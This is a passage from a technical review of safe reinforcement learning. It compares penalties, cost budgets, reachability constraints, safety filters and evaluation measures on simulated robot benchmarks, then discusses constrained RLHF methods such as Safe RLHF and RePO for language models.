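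In this example, the disagreement disappears when the budget is zero, because the right policy never takes the risk and any penalty above 1 produces that policy. So the strongest argument for budgets over penalties applies to harms that designers will tolerate in moderation, and it doesn't show that an absolute prohibition needs a budget.

### When the budget is zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive budget makes no sense for catastrophic failures. A robot may use some of its battery, but no collision with a person is acceptable. They therefore require J_c = 0. Because costs are never negative, this rules out any violation, whatever the discount factor.

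This strict requirement causes trouble for primal-dual methods. With d = 0 the update becomes

λ ← λ + ηJ_c

and λ can never fall. Every accident in early training raises the penalty permanently, including accidents that a better-trained agent would not repeat. Wagner and colleagues say this makes the result very sensitive to the starting value, since a low λ may permit unsafe behaviour and a high one can leave the agent too cautious to do its task. If the policy always keeps a little randomness, some cost may remain forever, and λ then never stops rising.

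It's also possible that no finite λ is large enough. But in a problem with finitely many states and actions, a large enough λ always exists if at least one policy has zero cost. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, and each unsafe one has a ratio of extra reward to cost, so λ only has to exceed the largest of these ratios.

This argument can fail when the range of actions is continuous. Suppose an agent sets a dial to x, between 0 and 1, and receives a reward of x and a cost of x². Only x = 0 meets a budget of zero. For a penalty λ of at least 0.5, the agent maximises x − λx² by choosing x = 1/(2λ), which is 0.1 when λ = 5 and 0.01 when λ = 50, but never 0. Near zero the cost shrinks faster than the reward, so a small enough violation always gains more reward than it loses to the penalty. This doesn't contradict Massiani and colleagues' finite-penalty result, because in their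 setting leaving the safe region leads to a failure with a fixed penalty.

Theorems about budgets usually exclude such cases by assuming *strict feasibility*, meaning that some policy's cost is strictly below the budget. No policy can have a cost below zero, so those theorems don't apply to a zero budget.

While the agent still violates the constraint, CPO may spend most of its updates on recovery steps, and Wagner and colleagues show that these can lead to a poor final policy. Suppose a robot earns reward by entering a room where one of two actions may cause damage. The best policy is to enter and choose the other action. Because an untrained robot sometimes picks the dangerous action, entering more often would raise the expected cost, so a recovery step never makes it do that. If the robot enters half the time at the start, it can never earn more than half of the best return, even after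 it has learned to act safely inside.

### Asking for part of the possible improvement

SB-TRPO (Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation) avoids this by demanding less at each update. It estimates the lowest cost that any policy in the trust region could reach, then requires only a fraction β of that improvement:

J_c(new) ≤ J_c(old) − β × (J_c(old) − lowest reachable cost)

If the current cost is 8 and the lowest reachable cost is 4, β = 0.75 requires the new cost to be 5 or less. Within that limit, the algorithm works to increase reward. In the room example, the robot can now learn the safe action without having to avoid the room as much as possible. With β = 1, the rule is essentially the same as CPO's.

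Wagner and colleagues prove that, in finite problems, the idealised updates converge to the lowest possible cost and, if β is below 1, to the highest reward available at that cost. In the program they tested, they replace the exact update with a weighted mixture of two steps, one towards more reward and one towards less cost.

They ran SB-TRPO and ten other methods on seven tasks in Safety Gymnasium, all with a budget of zero. Each agent trained for 20 million steps, with five runs per method. The table covers four of the tasks and four of the methods. Each entry gives the "safe reward", which is the average return when any episode with a violation counts as 0, followed by the share of episodes without a violation. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are primal-dual methods.

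| Method | Car Circle | Car Push | Car Goal | Hopper Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 (99%) | 0.38 (71%) | 1.4 (66%) | 860 (100%) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.5 (86%) | −0.13 (65%) | 1.2 (45%) | 510 (58%) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 (81%) | −0.19 (89%) | 0.23 (75%) | 72 (60%) |
| CPO | 0.96 (99%) | −1.3 (93%) | −0.73 (82%) | 880 (100%) |

SB-TRPO balanced return and safety better than the other methods on most tasks, although CPO did as well on Hopper Velocity. On Car Push and Car Goal, CPO had fewer unsafe episodes but a negative return, so it was safe mainly because it failed at the task.

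None of the methods came close to the target of zero on the harder tasks. On Car Goal, a third of SB-TRPO's episodes contained a violation, and its average cost was 18 per episode, which would have met the common benchmark budget of 25.

According to the theorem, every β below 1 leads to the same final result. In the experiments, however, changing β between 0.6 and 0.9 moved the agents steadily from more reward to more safety, so β worked like another penalty weight. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy estimates explain part of the remaining violations, and they recommend additional safeguards when the agent is in use. They do not address safety during training, which they assume takes place in a simulator.

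When Wagner and colleagues loosened the rival methods' budget to a cost of 15 per episode, those methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, their rewards rose modestly and their safety clearly declined.

### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

As in the mop robot example, an agent can meet a budget on average and still exceed it in individual episodes. Suppose the agent chooses between a risky and a safe action ten times per episode, each risky action has a cost of 1, and the total budget is 3. If the agent takes the risky action with probability 0.3 each time, its expected cost is exactly 3, but it will exceed the budget in about 35% of episodes.

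Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues proposed in 2022, prevents this by adding the remaining budget z to the state. Without discounting, z changes as follows:

z₀ = d and zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ

If z falls below zero, the agent receives a large negative number instead of its usual reward. In the example, an agent that has learned to avoid this penalty takes three risks in every episode and then stops. It doesn't need to act randomly, because its policy can depend on z.

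Sauté RL is relevant to the debate about scalar rewards because it enforces a limit on total cost with an ordinary reward, once the state records the cost so far. But it solves a different problem from the original CMDP, because it limits the total in every episode with probability 1, while a CMDP limits the average across episodes.

With a budget of zero, z provides no useful information before the first violation. The method then becomes a penalty for entering a failure state, and the penalty must be large enough to deter the agent, as in the previous section. The agent must also learn from experience what happens when it exceeds the budget. Wachi and colleagues accordingly credit Sauté RL with safety after convergence but not during training.

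A remaining budget also gives no warning of irrecoverable states, because an agent can enter one without having spent anything.

### Constraining what can still go wrong

Reachability methods instead check whether a violation can still occur from the current state, which connects them to the viability kernel and to Hans and colleagues' supercritical states.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method, Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL), which estimates the worst violation still to come. Where the agent can avoid all violations, it must do so, and it maximises reward within that limit. Elsewhere, it tries to minimise the worst violation.

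Ganai and colleagues object to the second rule. If a violation of size 5 is already unavoidable, any number of later violations of size 4 won't change the maximum, so the agent might keep breaking the limit forever, even when it could return to safety. RCRL also works only when neither the environment nor the policy is random.

Their own method, RESPO, estimates the probability φ(s) of at least one violation at any time from state s onwards:

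φ(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise the average of φ(s′) over the possible next states s′

If all next states are equally likely, and half have φ = 0 and half have φ = 0.5, then φ(s) = 0.25. The agent thus gets a warning before the first violation.

In an environment without randomness, RESPO requires a cost of zero from every starting state where that is possible. From the other states it minimises the discounted total cost, so later violations also count. Ganai and colleagues prove that this minimisation brings the agent back to safety whenever a route exists, provided the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. In random environments, φ replaces the strict division into recoverable and irrecoverable states.

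A reachability constraint therefore suits collisions better than a budget, because it applies to each starting state separately. Under a positive CMDP budget, safe episodes from easy starting states can offset crashes from difficult ones. The reachability constraint also doesn't require an agent to avoid a violation that has become unavoidable, whereas a single λ with a budget of zero would keep rising. But the agent has to learn φ from data, and an estimate of zero doesn't prove that the true probability is zero. RESPO's convergence theorem guarantees that training eventually reaches a locally optimal policy, but it doesn't bound the violations during training.

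### Reacting to violations sooner

Most recent work keeps the ordinary budget and tries to correct the slow response of λ. Some methods apply the penalty before the agent reaches its limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a barrier that pushes the agent towards safety more strongly as the expected cost approaches d.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, present a similar idea called IP3O. If x = J_c − d is the amount by which a policy exceeds its budget, their penalty is k times

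x when x ≥ 0, and α(e^(x/α) − 1) when x < 0

Below the limit this is negative, so it acts as a bonus for staying safe. The bonus levels off at kα, which is meant to stop the agent from becoming so cautious that it neglects its task. The weight k stays fixed during training, so it doesn't oscillate as λ does.

Hazra and colleagues claim that the best policy for this penalty also solves the original problem whenever k is at least as large as the correct multiplier. The single choice between risk and safety, where the correct multiplier is 1, is a counterexample. With k = 2, the best policy for the penalty takes the risk about 23% of the time when α = 0.1 and never when α = 0.5, although the budget allows 30%. Just below the limit, a weight of 2 makes a further reduction in cost worth more than the reward it gives up. The agent stays within the budget, but designers who choose a large k to be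 sure of safety will lose some reward.

The penalty in IP3O has an advantage over a fixed penalty on each event because it can lead to a policy under which the event has an intermediate probability, such as 23%. This is possible because IP3O applies a nonlinear function to the policy's *expected* cost, which no reward for individual steps can do.

CSPO, which Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, introduced, keeps the adjustable λ and adds a temporary correction while the agent is over budget:

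effective penalty = λ + a × (J_c − d) / G²

Here a is a number between 0 and 1, and G measures how strongly the cost responds to a small change in the policy. Suppose λ = 0.5, a = 0.85 and the agent is 5 over budget. The effective penalty rises immediately to 1.56 if G = 2, but only to 0.67 if G = 5, because a small change in the policy is then enough and a larger penalty would overshoot. The correction vanishes when the cost is back within the budget, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem.

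The four approaches put pressure on the agent at different times:

| Method | Penalty per unit of cost when under budget | Penalty per unit of cost when over budget | With a budget of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual | λ, which falls | λ, which rises | λ never falls |
| Yang and colleagues | Rises as the limit approaches | Fixed at its maximum | A fixed penalty |
| IP3O | Rises towards k as the limit approaches | Fixed at k | A fixed penalty |
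| CSPO | λ, which falls | λ plus a correction | λ never falls, but the correction can |

The last column follows from the formulas. A budget of zero leaves no room below the limit, so a penalty cannot begin before the limit is reached. The designer must then go back to choosing a fixed penalty and hoping it is large enough.

Both IP3O and CSPO did well in tests with a budget of 25 per episode. Hazra and colleagues report that IP3O had the lowest violations overall on two groups of simulated robot tasks and came close to the best method on a third. They used a different α for each group. On two running robots, reducing α from 0.5 to 0.1 increased reward but led to frequent violations.

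On all four navigation tasks tested, CSPO earned the highest return of the methods that stayed within the budget. With a running robot called HalfCheetah, it earned about 2,008, less than the 2,871 earned by FOCOPS, which also stayed within the budget. CSPO took longer to recover in steep regions, where it pushes more gently. A simulated humanoid needed about six rounds of training to get back within its budget there, compared with about two in flat regions.

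CSPO's tests did not include IP3O, so they don't show which method is better. For a tolerable harm, such as wear on a machine, CSPO has the sounder theory because its correction leaves the best policy unchanged. However, its guarantee of progress covers only violations above a certain size, so an agent may stay slightly over budget for some time. For harm that must never occur, both methods still need a filter or another independent safeguard, because they learn what is unsafe from costs the agent has already incurred.

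## What does each approach cost in violations, samples and performance?

The methods in the previous sections all reduce violations, but they differ in how much reward they give up and how many accidents happen during training. They are hard to compare because researchers mostly test new budget methods against older ones, and often evaluate only the final policy. A few studies compare different families of methods on the same task.

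### Safety Gym and the case for constraints

Until 2019, research groups tested their methods on different tasks, which made the results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced a shared set of simulated tasks that keep reward and cost separate. OpenAI announced the tasks in *Safety Gym* (2019) as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints "while training".

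Ray and colleagues also argued that the field should adopt constraints instead of penalties. A designer can't check before training whether the size of a penalty matches the required level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy doesn't keep the agent safe while it learns. A safety rule that is separate from the task reward can also carry over to new tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

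They also rejected a minimum on the return because it mixes safety with task performance. The same objection applies to the turbine's reward floor. They rejected the requirement that an agent always be able to get back to earlier states because some irreversible actions are good.

The argument about training is incomplete because a constraint protects the agent during learning only if the algorithm can enforce it then, and the experiments show that this is hard to do.

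The experiments used three robots: Point drives and turns on a flat surface, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. Every robot had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box, with either some or many hazards nearby, for a total of 18 tasks. Each unsafe step added 1 to the cost, and the limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Each method had three training runs per task. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that received no information about costs. All figures are averages over the 18 tasks, relative to PPO.

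| Method | Final return | Final cost above the budget | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the budget but lost two thirds or more of the return. The loss was greater on tasks with more hazards. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 51% of PPO's return on the easier tasks and 15% on the harder ones. On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned no return. CPO kept 55% of PPO's return there but exceeded the budget by slightly more than PPO did.

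These results contradict the original tests of CPO, where it enforced its limit better than a primal-dual method. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failures to approximation errors and conclude that their tasks were harder. They also left out the learned failure predictor that CPO had used in most of its original tests, and that predictor may account for some of CPO's earlier success.

The study can't settle whether constraints are better than penalties, because none of its agents had a fixed penalty.

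### One penalty weight on 24 tasks

*CRAX* fills this gap by including PPOCost, which subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight of 1, and comparing it with seven other methods on eight tasks at three difficulty levels. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, usually with ten runs per method, and the cost budget was again 25 per episode. In the table, the "best safe result" is the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the budget.

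| Method | How it handles cost | Tasks within budget, out of 24 | Best safe results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrange multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Multiplier that also reacts to the trend in cost | 19 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Remaining budget in the state | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows while cost exceeds the budget | 17 | 8 |
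| FOCOPS | Limited policy updates | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |

The same penalty weight was too strong on some tasks and far too weak on others. At the middle level of difficulty, PPOCost's cost per episode was 0.4 on a task that limits a humanoid's speed and 333 on one where a robot pushes a block past hazards. This supports Ray and colleagues' complaint that designers can't tell in advance what a penalty will do. *CRAX* cites Julien Roy and colleagues for the related point that designers often find a constraint easier to state than a reward.

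But a fixed penalty that happens to suit the task can outperform an adjustable one. On the easiest version of Point Circle, PPOCost earned a reward of 103.8 with a cost of 11.9, while PPOLag earned 89.9 and slightly exceeded the budget with a cost of 25.3. PPOCost also had the best safe result on the hardest version of Walker Pathway, with about twice PPOLag's reward. The experiment shows that one penalty weight doesn't work across tasks. A designer with a single task could try several weights, but each trial adds violations.

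In some of PPOLag's 23 successes, the agent did almost nothing. On the hardest version of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot has to walk without using four of its feet, PPOLag had a cost of 1.4 and a reward of zero. An agent can therefore get an excellent safety score without attempting the task.

PPOSauté did badly, even though in theory it keeps every episode within the budget. Like other methods that turn a budget into a penalty, it still needs a penalty of the right size. With a penalty of only 1 for exceeding the budget, its cost on Point Goal was 94, close to PPO's. Raising the penalty to 20 lowered the cost to 12 but also lowered the reward to −11.

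The reward lost to the budget itself is hard to measure, because PPO, the obvious reference, had not found a very good policy on the harder versions of Point Goal. P3O and FOCOPS both earned more than twice as much reward as PPO there while staying at or near the budget. Avoiding hazards probably isn't the reason, since PPOSauté also earned twice as much without keeping to the budget. A more direct test set PPOLag's budget to 15, 25 and 35. The agent lost much more reward when the budget fell from 25 to 15 than it gained when the budget rose from 25 to 35.

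### Fast learners broke the budget most

For four of the methods, *CRAX* also measures violations during training. Its measure is the average amount by which the cost exceeds the budget d, as a fraction of d:

average overshoot = average over training of max(C − d, 0) / d

where C is the cost per episode at a given point in training. A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the budget by half on average.

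P3O had the best safe result most often and learned fastest on average, but it had the highest overshoot on almost every task where any method exceeded the budget. On Humanoid Velocity, its average overshoot was larger than the budget itself. FOCOPS stayed within the budget throughout training on that task but earned less than a tenth of PPOLag's reward. PPOPID had less overshoot than PPOLag on every task where either exceeded the budget, and the two learned at similar speeds on average. PPOPID's quicker reaction to rising cost therefore seems worthwhile.

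On the two tasks where a simple robot pushes a block or drives in a circle near a boundary, every method had noticeable violations.

### Rankings that change from study to study

Most researchers now use Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, introduced. Its tasks have not produced a stable ranking. CPO did poorly in 2019, but in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* it was the only one of five methods to finish within the budget on the circle task:

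| Method | Final return | Final cost (limit 25) | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 35.5 | 13.2 | 0.05 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.8 | 74.7 | 0.17 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 57.5 | 182.4 | 0.33 |
| SAC with a smoothed barrier | 44.5 | 119.5 | 0.24 |
| WCSAC | 1.3 | 92.7 | 0.18 |

On the goal task in the same study, CPO had the lowest cost per step during training, but its final return was just below zero. The two methods above WCSAC in the table had final returns of about 26. All five methods exceeded the budget at the end.

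Some of the disagreement probably comes from chance and tuning. In *CRAX*, the 95% confidence interval of the final scores was about ±40% of the average with three training runs and ±22% with five. The 2019 and 2024 studies both used three. On two tasks, three runs happened to agree closely, but later runs contradicted them. Ordinary learning settings also mattered more than safety settings. Changing PPO's limit on the size of policy updates raised PPOLag's reward on the block-pushing task from 25 to 81, above FOCOPS's.

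Newer comparisons improve on older ones by using stricter limits. *SGPC* (2026) tests on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with budgets of 25, 15 and 5, and with five training runs each. But four of its five off-policy baselines use Lagrange multipliers and none uses a fixed penalty or a filter, so the comparison covers only one family of methods.

### A penalty, a budget and a filter on one car

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested all three families on the same task. A simulated car had to reach a corner of a square, but the shortest route crossed a forbidden circle in the middle. The safety rate is the share of 100 test episodes that ran to full length without a violation. The figures are averages over ten training runs, and the return is given with its standard deviation.

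| Method | Return | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 46.4 ± 20.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.4 ± 4.6 | 85.5% |
| Large penalty for entering the forbidden area | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 100% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 2.8 ± 2.3 | 100% |
| Learned filter | 7.1 ± 3.4 | 100% |

Three methods kept the car safe in every test, and the filter had the highest return of the three. This fits the idea that a filter interferes less with the task than a penalty does. But the filtered car earned only 15% of the unconstrained return. Nobody calculated the best return a safe policy could achieve here, so we can't tell how much of the loss was unavoidable because the car had to go around the circle, and how much came from the filter being stricter than necessary.

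There is some evidence that the filter can be overcautious. It overrides any action whose estimated safety value is below a threshold. In theory the threshold should be 0, but the learned estimates were imperfect, so Sue and colleagues tried different values and chose 67. Higher thresholds increased safety but reduced reward. On a real soft robotic limb, where the simulator used for training had a typical error of about 15 degrees, they had to raise the threshold to 90. The filter then kept the limb within its 30-degree limit but was very conservative.

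The 100% figures apply only to finished policies. The filter learned what was unsafe from training episodes in which the simulated car entered the forbidden area, and the penalised car also entered it during training. The result supports filtering a trained agent, but it doesn't show that an agent can learn such a filter safely.

### What the usual measures miss

The choice of measure can change which method looks safest. Ray and colleagues recommended the *cost rate*, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. It includes every unsafe step, and designers can use it to compare training runs of different lengths. The average training episode met the budget d if the cost rate times the episode length is at most d. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that an agent whose behaviour swings wildly can have the same cost rate as one that behaves steadily, although the swings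 are worse.

Suppose three agents train on episodes of 1,000 steps with a budget of 25, and each unsafe step costs 1.

| Agent | Cost rate | Average overshoot | Longest unsafe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 scattered unsafe steps in every episode | 0.025 | 0 | 1 step |
| 25 unsafe steps in a row in every episode | 0.025 | 0 | 25 steps |
| 50 scattered unsafe steps per episode in the first half of training, then none | 0.025 | 0.5 | 1 step |

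The cost rate is the same for all three. Only the last agent gets less than a perfect score on *CRAX*'s overshoot measure, even though the other two never stop taking unsafe steps. For a machine that overheats if it stays in a dangerous state, the middle agent is the most worrying.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* proposed a measure for that case, called the expected maximum consecutive cost, or EMCC. For each batch of training episodes it calculates

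MCC = max over episodes in the batch of (longest unbroken run of unsafe steps / length of the episode)

EMCC is the average of this number over many batches. Two agents with the same total cost in a 50-step episode score 0.16 and 0.06 if their longest runs of unsafe steps are eight and three. The paper calculates EMCC separately for each third of training and averages only the worst 10% of batches, so that good batches don't hide the bad ones.

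It tested the measure on a task in which an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle. Three of the five methods show how much the measures can disagree on the hardest version:

| Method | Cost rate | EMCC in the last third of training | Cost of the final policy (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.19 | 9.00 |
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
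| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, but in the worst batches late in training, WCSAC's longest unsafe runs lasted about 25 of the 50 steps and CPO's about 10. The paper concludes that CPO explored more safely. But WCSAC ended with a safe policy and CPO didn't, so the better method depends on whether the agent trains in the real world or is only deployed there.

TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC because it had stopped exploring and took the shortest route through the forbidden area, with about nine unsafe steps each time. The paper therefore recommends reading EMCC together with the cost curve. A low, steady EMCC with a cost that stays above the limit means the agent has settled on an unsafe policy.

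EMCC is also biased against methods that collect more episodes per batch, because the highest value among several episodes tends to be above the value of a single episode. On this task, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten episodes per batch, while the other methods collected one. CPO still scored better than WCSAC, but the bias might explain some results in which the larger-batch methods looked worse.

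EMCC also treats duration as severity. That suits overheating, but a robot that hits a person hard for one step gets almost the best possible score. A designer who knows how severe each event is can include that severity in the cost signal. Some of *CRAX*'s tasks do this by assigning a higher cost the further a foot or robot goes into a hazard. Even then, when costs are summed, many small ones can equal a large one.

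Cost per episode can also be misleading when accidents end the episode. A hopping robot that falls over after a few steps has little time to break a speed limit. Early in training on such a task, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than the method with a smoothed barrier, but its episodes were much shorter and its EMCC was higher.

### How many samples strictness takes

An agent needs more data to meet its budget strictly than to meet it approximately. A simple calculation shows why, without relying on the training results of particular programs.

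Suppose a designer estimates the expected cost of each policy from simulated runs, with an error of at most e. Costs and returns both lie between 0 and 1, and the budget is d. If going slightly over budget is tolerable, the designer can accept any policy whose estimated cost is at most d + e. The best policy within the budget always passes, and every accepted policy has a true cost of at most d + 2e. To keep the excess within ε, e must be at most ε/2.

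If no excess is acceptable, the designer can accept only policies with an estimated cost of at most d − e. This may exclude the best policy, which might use the whole budget. Let the *slack* ζ (zeta) be d minus the cost of the safest policy. An agent can follow the safest policy in a fraction w of its runs and the best policy in the rest, which gives an expected cost of at most d − wζ. With w = 2e/ζ, this mixture is sure to pass the test and loses at most 2e/ζ of the return. To keep the loss within ε, the designer needs e = εζ/2.

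The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the number of runs per policy that is enough for each case is

approximate: 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²

strict: 2 ln(2/δ) / (ε²ζ²)

where δ is the accepted chance that the estimate is off by more than e. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the approximate version needs 738 runs. The strict version needs about 2,950 if the slack is 0.5 and about 73,800 if it is 0.1. Testing many policies at once requires a smaller δ for each of them, but the ratio between the two versions stays at 1/ζ².

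This calculation covers one simple procedure, so it doesn't rule out a better one. With a budget of zero, the slack is also zero, and the formula gives no finite number of runs.

The designer can instead look for policies that have never caused a violation. But n runs without a violation only show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a violation per run is below about 3/n. Showing that this chance is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such runs, and no number of runs can show that it is zero.

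Suppose an unsafe action causes damage with probability μ each time the agent uses it, and the agent never repeats an action that has caused damage. The action takes 1/μ uses on average to cause damage, so rarer dangers take longer to find. But each unsafe action causes damage only once, so an agent that has to learn about M unrelated unsafe actions this way will have up to M accidents, however long it trains.

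*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* uses the same basic idea of learning which actions to rule out. M can be enormous for a robot with continuous controls, so it must also learn from one accident to avoid similar actions. With Thomas and colleagues' method, some of the accidents happen in imagined runs instead of real ones, as long as the method's model predicts them correctly.

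By comparison, budget methods commit far more violations than are needed to learn what is dangerous. A *CRAX* agent that stays exactly at its limit on Point Goal for 500 million steps has a total cost of 12.5 million. Ray and colleagues point out that standard model-free agents without a memory of past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them, and they expected agents with a memory to do better. The 2024 results don't clearly support this. The three methods that reuse stored experience often kept having long unsafe runs late in training, while unsafe runs became shorter for the two methods that don't reuse it.

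### Who knew about the danger beforehand

Many comparisons between hard constraints and penalties give the constrained agent information that the penalised agent has to discover through accidents. In Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments, a human overseer, or a program trained to imitate one, already recognised catastrophic actions and blocked them, while agents with penalties alone had to learn which actions were catastrophic. The penalised agents' additional accidents therefore reflect their lack of the overseer's knowledge at least as much as the lack of blocking.

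Provably safe methods start with an even larger advantage, because they have a model that covers every danger. If the other agent in a comparison lacks such a model, it is more informative to compare how much reward each one loses.

Demonstrations cause the same problem. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) compares agents that learn from expert behaviour against SAC, which receives no safety information. In one of its Safety-Gymnasium tests, two of the older demonstration methods cut the safety cost by 91% but kept only 14% and 20% of SAC's reward. SAC is a useful reference for the reward, but comparing against it gives little evidence about whether demonstrations are better than a penalty, since a penalised agent could also have started by imitating the expert.

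These comparisons are still useful to a designer who already has an overseer, a simulator or a set of demonstrations and wants to know whether using it is worth the effort. To compare the methods themselves, researchers would have to give every agent the same information, for example by letting the penalised agent practise in the simulator used to train the filter. They would also have to count the violations in every run used to choose a penalty weight or a filter's threshold, because on a real machine those runs do damage too.

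## How does the choice arise in training language models?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and an episode is usually one answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called the *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

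A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harm, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer follows the request better, but a refusal is safer. Developers can subtract harm from helpfulness, which is a soft penalty, or set a limit on harm. If they set a limit, they also have to decide whether it applies to every answer or only to the average across answers.

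### Two models and a multiplier

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, combined safe reinforcement learning with RLHF, they believe for the first time. Their crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* C on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

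The cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. A score of 0 marks the boundary, so the natural requirement is

C ≤ 0 for every answer

Dai and colleagues state this as their goal, but they found it hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They replaced it with a limit on the average,

E[C] + d ≤ 0

where d adjusts how strict the limit is. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the limit. This is another case of researchers posing one safety problem and solving a milder one.

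The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, with new labels and new reward and cost models each time. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that made the model misbehave (red-teaming). Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human evaluators also found the final model much more helpful.

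Dai and colleagues compared the multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more, and of 0.5 or less, improved performance on one goal but worsened it on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the multiplier. This is a fairer test than many in robotics, because the penalised models were trained with the same information about harm as the constrained one. However, another language model, GPT-4, judged the results, and the test covered only one starting model.

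### How safe answers make room for a harmful one

Unlike the robot tasks, Safe RLHF gives very safe answers a negative cost, which can offset the cost of a harmful answer elsewhere. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation" and illustrate it with two prompts. Their remedy, shown in the last column, is to count only positive costs.

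| Answer | Cost C | max(C, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| To the first prompt | −10 | 0 |
| To the second prompt | 5 | 5 |
| Average | −2.5 | 2.5 |

The average cost is below zero, so the model meets the limit even though its second answer is harmful. If the first answer's cost were −20, the second could have a cost as high as 20 and the model would still meet the limit. The multiplier λ doesn't correct this, because it falls while the average is under the limit, which reduces the penalty on the harmful answer.

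Peng and colleagues also found the problem when training a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer, but training with their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), reduced the number of unsafe answers.

RePO trains on harmless answers for helpfulness alone and applies a penalty only to harmful ones. After each batch, the penalty weight changes as follows:

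λ ← min( λ + α × average of max(C, 0), λ_max )

Here α sets the step size. As in a primal-dual method with a zero budget, the weight λ never falls, so Peng and colleagues cap it at λ_max to stop it growing out of control. They prove that the constraint on every answer is equivalent to a problem in which λ has no upper limit. The cap breaks that equivalence because a helpful enough answer can outweigh a limited penalty, so in practice RePO enforces a hard constraint with a soft penalty.

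The constraint also can't be met exactly if the model samples its tokens at random, as language models usually do. Every possible answer, including the harmful ones, then has some probability, however small.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on people's preferences without reinforcement learning. "Change in reward" measures helpfulness relative to the starting model.

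| Starting model | Training | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
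| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Llama trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost far below zero, yet the cost model rated 23% of its answers harmful, so safe answers were compensating for many harmful ones. RePO reduced that share to under 9% without making the model less helpful, so limiting the cost of each answer seems clearly better than limiting the average. But neither method came close to eliminating harmful answers.

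### High confidence in an average

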